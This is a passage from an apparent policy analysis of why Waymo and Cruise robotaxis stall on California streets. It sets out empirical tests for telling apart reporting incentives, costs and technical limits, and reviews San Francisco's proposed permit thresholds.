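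Costs explain the delays in reaching Waymo better than they explain the freezing. Waymo could have paid more people to answer its hotline, and it had too few to handle the calls during the blackout. Technical limits better explain why a car freezes in front of an officer. If the software can't tell whether a raised hand means "stop" or "come forward", programming it to proceed more readily could send the car toward the officer.

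### Stalls on flooded streets

The most recent group of stalls happened during the San Francisco floods of November 2026, six months after Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving onto flooded roads.

The recall may have contributed to the stalls. Stopping at the edge of deep water is better than driving in, but a car that can't turn around still blocks the street. If the stalled cars did this, a penalty for driving on would have led to more stopping, as the model predicts when the expected cost of proceeding rises. If they instead drove into the water and broke down, the recall had failed to fix the original problem, and a lower stopping threshold might have prevented the stalls.

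Waymo had been reporting stalls to the CPUC for almost two years by then. Such failures therefore still happened under a reporting duty, though the floods don't show whether the duty had made them rarer. Several cars are a small part of a fleet of about 1,000, and there is no public count of how many others reached flooded streets and turned around safely.

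## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

A fall in stalls would fit all three explanations. A company might have made its cars stop less readily because it had to report stalls or because stalls had become expensive, or its software might have become better at interpreting the road. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at when and where stalls fell and what else changed.

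| What to look at | If crash-only reporting caused the stalls | If costs set the number of stalls | If technical limits caused the stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often cars stall | Falls once companies must report stalls, mainly where the rule applies | Falls as stalls become more expensive, with or without a rule | Falls when better software arrives, in every city that gets it |
| How long stalls last | Falls, especially for stops near the reporting limit | Falls most where a long stall is expensive | Depends on how confusing the scene is |
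| Crashes and violations | Rise as stalls fall | Rise as stalls fall | Stay level or fall along with stalls |
| Empty and occupied cars | Little difference, because both count | Occupied cars get help sooner | Little difference at the same place and time |
| Timing of changes | Around January and April 2025, when California's stall reporting began | Around expansions, sanctions and rising retrieval bills | Follows engineering progress |

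No single row of the table distinguishes all three explanations. If crashes rise as stalls fall, the company has probably raised its stopping threshold, but the crashes don't show whether it did so because of the reporting rule or because of commercial and legal costs. If occupied cars get help sooner than empty ones, costs are affecting how the company responds, but the cars may still have stopped because the software was uncertain.

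### Comparing California with other states

California has required stall reports since January 2025. Researchers could compare the change in its stall rate with the change in states that have no such rule. The rates below, in stalls per 100,000 trips, are invented.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Other states | 18 | 13 | −5 |

Stalls per 100,000 trips fell by eight in California and by five elsewhere, perhaps because the software improved. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in California, giving an estimated effect of the rule of three fewer stalls per 100,000 trips.

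An effect that small is hard to detect. If each of the four rates came from a million trips, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 2.5. With three million trips per rate, the typical error would still be about 1.4. Waymo made only about 3.1 million trips in California in 2024, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles companies' filings with the CPUC. The real error would be larger because stalls often come in groups.

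Researchers also have to use rates instead of raw counts. Waymo's California trips fell by a third between May and June 2025, soon after the full definition of a stoppage event took effect. The number of stalls probably fell that month too, regardless of the rule's effect.

Shared software is a more serious problem. Suppose two points of the five-point drop in stalls elsewhere came from an update Waymo wrote because of California's rule. Without the rule, stalls elsewhere would have fallen by only three points, so the rule's true effect in California is −5 points. The estimate would still be −3, and if the rule had changed the cars equally everywhere, the estimate would be zero.

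California's decisions affect cars in other states. When the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, the company also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The comparison would work better for things that a company arranges city by city, such as the number of field crews, so it is more likely to show a change in how fast cars get help than in how readily they stop.

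Texas is a possible comparison state. Cities there are not allowed to regulate robotaxis, but Austin keeps a public incident log, which staff update weekly from 311 requests and other departments' reports. According to the city's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, nobody validates the reports. Phoenix may be a better match for the years before the rule, since driverless Waymos were already carrying riders in its suburbs in 2021.

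Texas has since changed its rules, and companies have needed state authorization to operate commercially since May 28, 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Any comparison with Texas is therefore easier to interpret if it ends in May 2026. The department also opened a public complaint process for serious safety concerns, according to its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The complaints won't provide much data on stalls, because the department's reviews concern serious injury or death. In August 2026 testimony, *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank, argued that it was too soon to judge the program.

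Even a clear finding of no effect would not rule out the reporting explanation, because Waymo's stall reports are heavily redacted and a rule requiring public disclosure of stalls might have a different effect.

### Looking for stops that end just before two minutes

California requires a report for each stoppage of two minutes or more. If companies care about that limit, an unusual number of stops should end just before two minutes.

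Suppose longer stops are steadily rarer, so that a company would normally have 95 stops lasting 110 to 119 seconds and 90 lasting 120 to 129. If researchers instead found 140 and 45, about 45 stops would seem to have moved below the 120-second limit.

Waymo could have changed the numbers by clearing the cars faster, for example by putting requests at the front of the queue once they had waited 100 seconds. That would help the drivers behind, but only a little. It could also have changed how it labeled the stops, because someone has to decide when a stop began and whether the car needed outside help. Waymo says the need for help can't always be determined without expert review.

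Neither would mean that the cars had become more willing to drive on. A higher stopping threshold should reduce stops both under and over two minutes long, without a sudden drop at the two-minute mark. The test can therefore show that a company responds to the reporting rule, but not that crash-only reporting made its cars stop.

Researchers could compare stops in other states, where the two-minute mark has no significance. A cluster that appeared only in California would suggest that the rule caused it. Researchers would also need the cars' own records of when their wheels stopped and started turning to distinguish faster clearing from relabeling.

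The main weakness is that companies don't submit individual reports on stops shorter than two minutes. The CPUC's staff can see whether stops of 120 to 129 seconds are suspiciously rare, but not whether stops of 110 to 119 seconds are suspiciously common. Subtracting the individual reports from the fleet total gives the number of stops that lasted between 30 seconds and two minutes, but a growing share of these could reflect either faster clearing or relabeling.

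The definition that took effect in April 2025 left out stops that cars ended unaided. If the count dropped sharply on April 1, the size of the drop would indicate how many long stops Waymo considered the cars able to end alone. The CPUC cannot see later changes in that share, because those stops no longer appear in the reports.

### Comparing cheap stalls with expensive ones

If costs matter, a company should treat a stall differently when a passenger is on board, when the nearest field crew is far away, or when demand is high. The reporting rule does not distinguish between these cases. For example, it treats an empty car that blocks a lane for three minutes the same as an occupied one.

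The CPUC's reports on individual stops suit part of this test well because they cover passengers and staff response times. Platform Aeronaut's monthly totals provide the miles needed to calculate rates. In December 2025, Waymo's California cars drove 57% of their miles with a passenger, 12% on the way to a pickup and 31% while waiting for a request.

Suppose Waymo had 1,000 long stops that month, 450 of them with a passenger on board. Occupied cars would then have had 94 long stops per million miles, and the other cars 150. That could mean that Waymo responds to occupied cars first, or that its cars are more likely to drive on with a passenger inside.

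A difference in how empty and occupied cars stop could also arise because they drive in different places. Empty cars may wait near depots or circle on quiet streets, while occupied cars go where riders want. A fair comparison would match cars at the same intersection and hour, or at least on the same type of street. The California Public Utilities Commission has allowed its staff to add a field that links each stop to a ride, which would make this easier.

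A passenger also raises the cost of a crash, since the company may have to pay for the passenger's injuries. In the decision model, the threshold stays the same if the costs of a stall and a crash both double. Costs could therefore fully determine when the cars stop, even if empty and occupied cars stop equally often. The length of the stall is a better measure, because the company has a reason to help a stopped car with a paying rider before an empty one.

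The distance to a field crew probably has an effect on how often cars stop that is too small to detect. By the earlier estimate, the chance of a retrieval added only about 5 cents to the cost of a request for help at Cruise, and doubling the crew's travel time would add a few cents more. Distance might still affect how long remote staff keep trying before they send someone.

Peak demand has the opposite problem, because several things change at once. A stalled car is more likely to cost the company a fare at rush hour, but the streets are also more crowded and the remote staff busier. More or longer stalls at 6 p.m. would therefore be weak evidence about costs. Shorter stalls at that hour, despite the extra traffic, would be better evidence that the company puts more effort into clearing cars when they earn the most.

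### Do crashes or violations rise as stalls fall?

Raising the stopping threshold causes more crashes, as in the earlier cone example, but improving perception doesn't have to. So if stalls fall while crashes or traffic violations rise, a higher threshold is a more likely cause than better perception.

Public figures allow a rough version of this test. Waymo's collisions in California rose from 6.2 to 7.1 per 100,000 trips between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker, while complaints fell from 15 to 13. Waymo was making its cars more assertive around that time, so this looks like what a higher threshold would produce.

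The evidence is weak, though. A difference in collision rates at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Trips were also about 4% longer in the fourth quarter, so each had slightly more opportunity for a collision, and the total includes collisions that other drivers caused. Complaints are also a poor measure of stalls, since the complaint rate fell in the fourth quarter despite the blackout.

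Crashes are too rare to reveal a modest change in the threshold. Suppose a company eliminates 100,000 stalls in a quarter by having its cars drive on, at a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash each time. That would add about ten crashes. Waymo had 266 collisions in California in the last quarter of 2025, and a count of that size typically varies by about 16 through chance alone. Ten extra crashes would be hard to distinguish from that variation, so the test could detect only a much larger increase in risk.

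Changes in the crash data are another problem. NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions in June 2025. According to the release notes for Waymo's published crash data (Waymo, 2025), one of the files has a new layout and no longer gives a combined result for Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo also left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. Researchers would do better to work from individual crash records and apply one definition throughout.

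Traffic violations may be more useful evidence than crashes because they are more common. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck is a sign of assertive driving even when nothing goes wrong. Since 2025, companies have had to tell the CPUC the type of violation for each citation. Police notices of noncompliance are another source, and according to Covington, companies must also report traffic violations to the DMV.

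The notices have no useful baseline, however, because police could not write them before July 2026. An increase during the first year might only mean that more officers were writing them. The cars' logs would record every line crossed, whether or not an officer was watching.

### Matching software releases to outside events

Another approach is to list the dates on which a company changed when its cars stop, and compare them with the dates of other events. Changes made just before January or April 2025 would support the reporting explanation. If the changes followed sanctions or came just before an expansion, costs and permit risk would be a more likely explanation. Changes that followed technical advances, such as a new sensor or a better way of recognizing cones, would support the technical explanation.

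Companies don't publish a full calendar of their software releases. The best-documented updates are in recall filings, which follow a safety problem and usually a regulator's attention, so a calendar built from public sources would make sanctions look more influential than they are. NHTSA could build a less biased calendar from crash reports, which include the date and the software version, but companies may keep the version confidential from the public.

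Software also takes time to write, so an update released in March 2025 might have begun as a response to the CPUC staff's May 2023 proposal or as ordinary, unrelated engineering work.

Worse, the outside pressures tend to arrive together. In 2023, the proposal for stall reports, the vote on expansion, the cut to Cruise's fleet, San Francisco's fire alerts and Cruise's suspension all came within about five months. The same thing happened in mid-2026:

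- April 28: the DMV adopts its new rules, including reports of immobilizations.
- May 15: Waymo sends the CPUC more information on rider safety during disruptions, as part of its application to expand (CPUC (2026)).
- May 28: Texas starts enforcing its authorization rules.
- June: Waymo recalls its cars over construction zones.
- July 1: California police gain the power to issue notices.
- July 4: Waymos stall around San Francisco's fireworks.
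- July 8: NHTSA writes to developers about emergency scenes.
- July 16: the San Francisco Chronicle reports that Mayor Lurie wants stricter rules, according to Benzinga's *San Francisco Mayor Calls for Stricter Robotaxi Rules After Waymo Traffic Chaos* (2026).
- August 14: the CPUC approves Waymo's expansion.

An update released on almost any day between late April and mid-September would fall within 30 days after one of these events, so a researcher who looked for a cause afterward would almost always find one. It would help to decide in advance which events should matter and how soon the response should come.

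The start of stall reporting in January 2025 is easier to separate from other events, but the fleet was still changing quickly. Waymo's monthly trips in California rose 59% between January and May. If its cars stalled less often that spring, the new rule and the needs of a growing business would both be plausible reasons.

### The missing baseline

California's official stall counts begin in January 2025, when the reporting rule took effect. They can show how stalls changed after that, but without official counts from before the rule, they can't show whether it reduced stalls. If Waymo cut its stalls in late 2024 to prepare for reporting, the first reports would show only the lower level, and the rule would seem to have had no effect.

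Researchers would have to build the earlier figures from emergency calls, fire department reports and transit delay logs, which city staff create to run their services, not to measure robotaxis. During the blackout, SFMTA found 32 of its 42 incidents through the 311 line for non-emergency requests and seven through 911. Fire department leaders reported three and transit operators another three, so some incidents evidently came from more than one source. Stalled Waymos blocked transit vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, but transit operators reported at most three of those seven known cases.

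One way around this is to measure how much the city's records miss. For 2025 and later, someone with access to both could compare the city's incidents with Waymo's reported stops on ordinary days. If the city recorded one in every 40 long stops, a month in 2023 with 100 recorded incidents would imply about 4,000 stops.

But people may have reported stalls more readily in 2023, when robotaxis were newer and in the news. If the city recorded one in 20 stalls that year, the true number was only 2,000. An error of that size could be larger than the effect of the rule. The blackout's ratio of one in 38 can't be applied to ordinary days either, because city staff were unusually busy and the public was unusually annoyed. Researchers could at least check whether different records agree, since publicity probably affects social media posts more than bus drivers' reports of blocked routes.

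The companies almost certainly have better data, since Cruise was able to count its retrievals in 2023 and Waymo's release criteria cover stalls. The CPUC's staff could still ask Waymo for records of its stops in 2023 and 2024. Cruise's records would have to come from General Motors, if it kept them.

### San Francisco's permit framework and its imaginary company

The lack of data also limited the city's plans. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to citywide commercial service. A company would advance only if it stayed within limits on crashes, stalls, retrievals and obstruction of first responders. The table gives some of these limits per 100 million miles, which SFCTA calls placeholders.

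| Event | Driverless pilot | Commercial phase 1 | Commercial phase 2 | Commercial phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stop over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stop over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
| Retrieval | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

SFCTA wanted to demonstrate the framework on a company's record but judged the existing data inadequate. It noted that before 2025, no California regulator had collected data on incidents without a crash, apart from disengagements. The CPUC's quarterly totals of complaints and citations were a partial exception. SFCTA instead used a simulation to generate synthetic data for an imaginary company called Omicron.

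Omicron's simulated cars made 219 stops of more than two minutes in 1.3 million miles of driverless pilot service. That is about 17,000 per 100 million miles, well within the limit. SFCTA chose the underlying rate itself, using local incident records, news reports and social media, so the exercise could show whether the procedure worked, but not how often real cars stall or whether a real company would pass.

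The few figures companies have disclosed suggest that the limits would restrict deployment. Cruise's 177 retrievals in early 2023 amount to about 8,700 per 100 million miles, which is above even the limit for a pilot. Its lower reported rate for June 2023 equals about 3,300, still slightly above the limit for the first commercial phase. The CPUC approved Cruise's citywide paid service that August.

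The strictest limit on stops of more than two minutes allows one every 8,000 miles. Waymo's cars drove 8.4 million miles in California in December 2025, so the limit would have allowed about 1,050 such stops statewide that month. Waymo had 1,593 on the evening of the blackout alone. SFCTA might not count some of these, such as those caused by ordinary congestion, but a single evening could still use up a month's allowance. Under SFCTA's proposal, the regulator would then decide whether the circumstances excused exceeding the limit.

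### Who could run the tests now?

Outsiders can already compare collisions with complaints. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page has public versions of Waymo's reports through June 2026, with monthly totals of trips and miles mostly unredacted. Outsiders can also compare incident logs in San Francisco and Austin, if they can find trip counts for Austin, and match known software changes to outside events. None of this measures stalls directly, so the results could only be suggestive.

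The CPUC's staff could use the reports they already hold to compare occupied cars with empty ones, check for a shortage of stops lasting just over two minutes, and track stalls per mile since April 2025. Outside researchers could do the same if the CPUC rejected Waymo's confidentiality claims, which it still listed as under review in August 2026.

Only the companies' own logs could show each stop of less than two minutes, stalls before 2025 or in other states, and violations that no police officer saw. The logs may also contain the software's estimate of the risk at the moment the car stopped. With those estimates, researchers could see directly whether the stopping threshold had changed, instead of inferring it from a handful of crashes.

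A company could also take scenes that stopped its cars in 2023 and run them through its current software in simulation. If the new software recognizes the cones and rates the path as safe, better perception explains why the car no longer stops. If its estimated uncertainty is as high as before but it drives on anyway, the company has raised the threshold for stopping. To learn why, researchers would need records of the meetings where managers approved the change.
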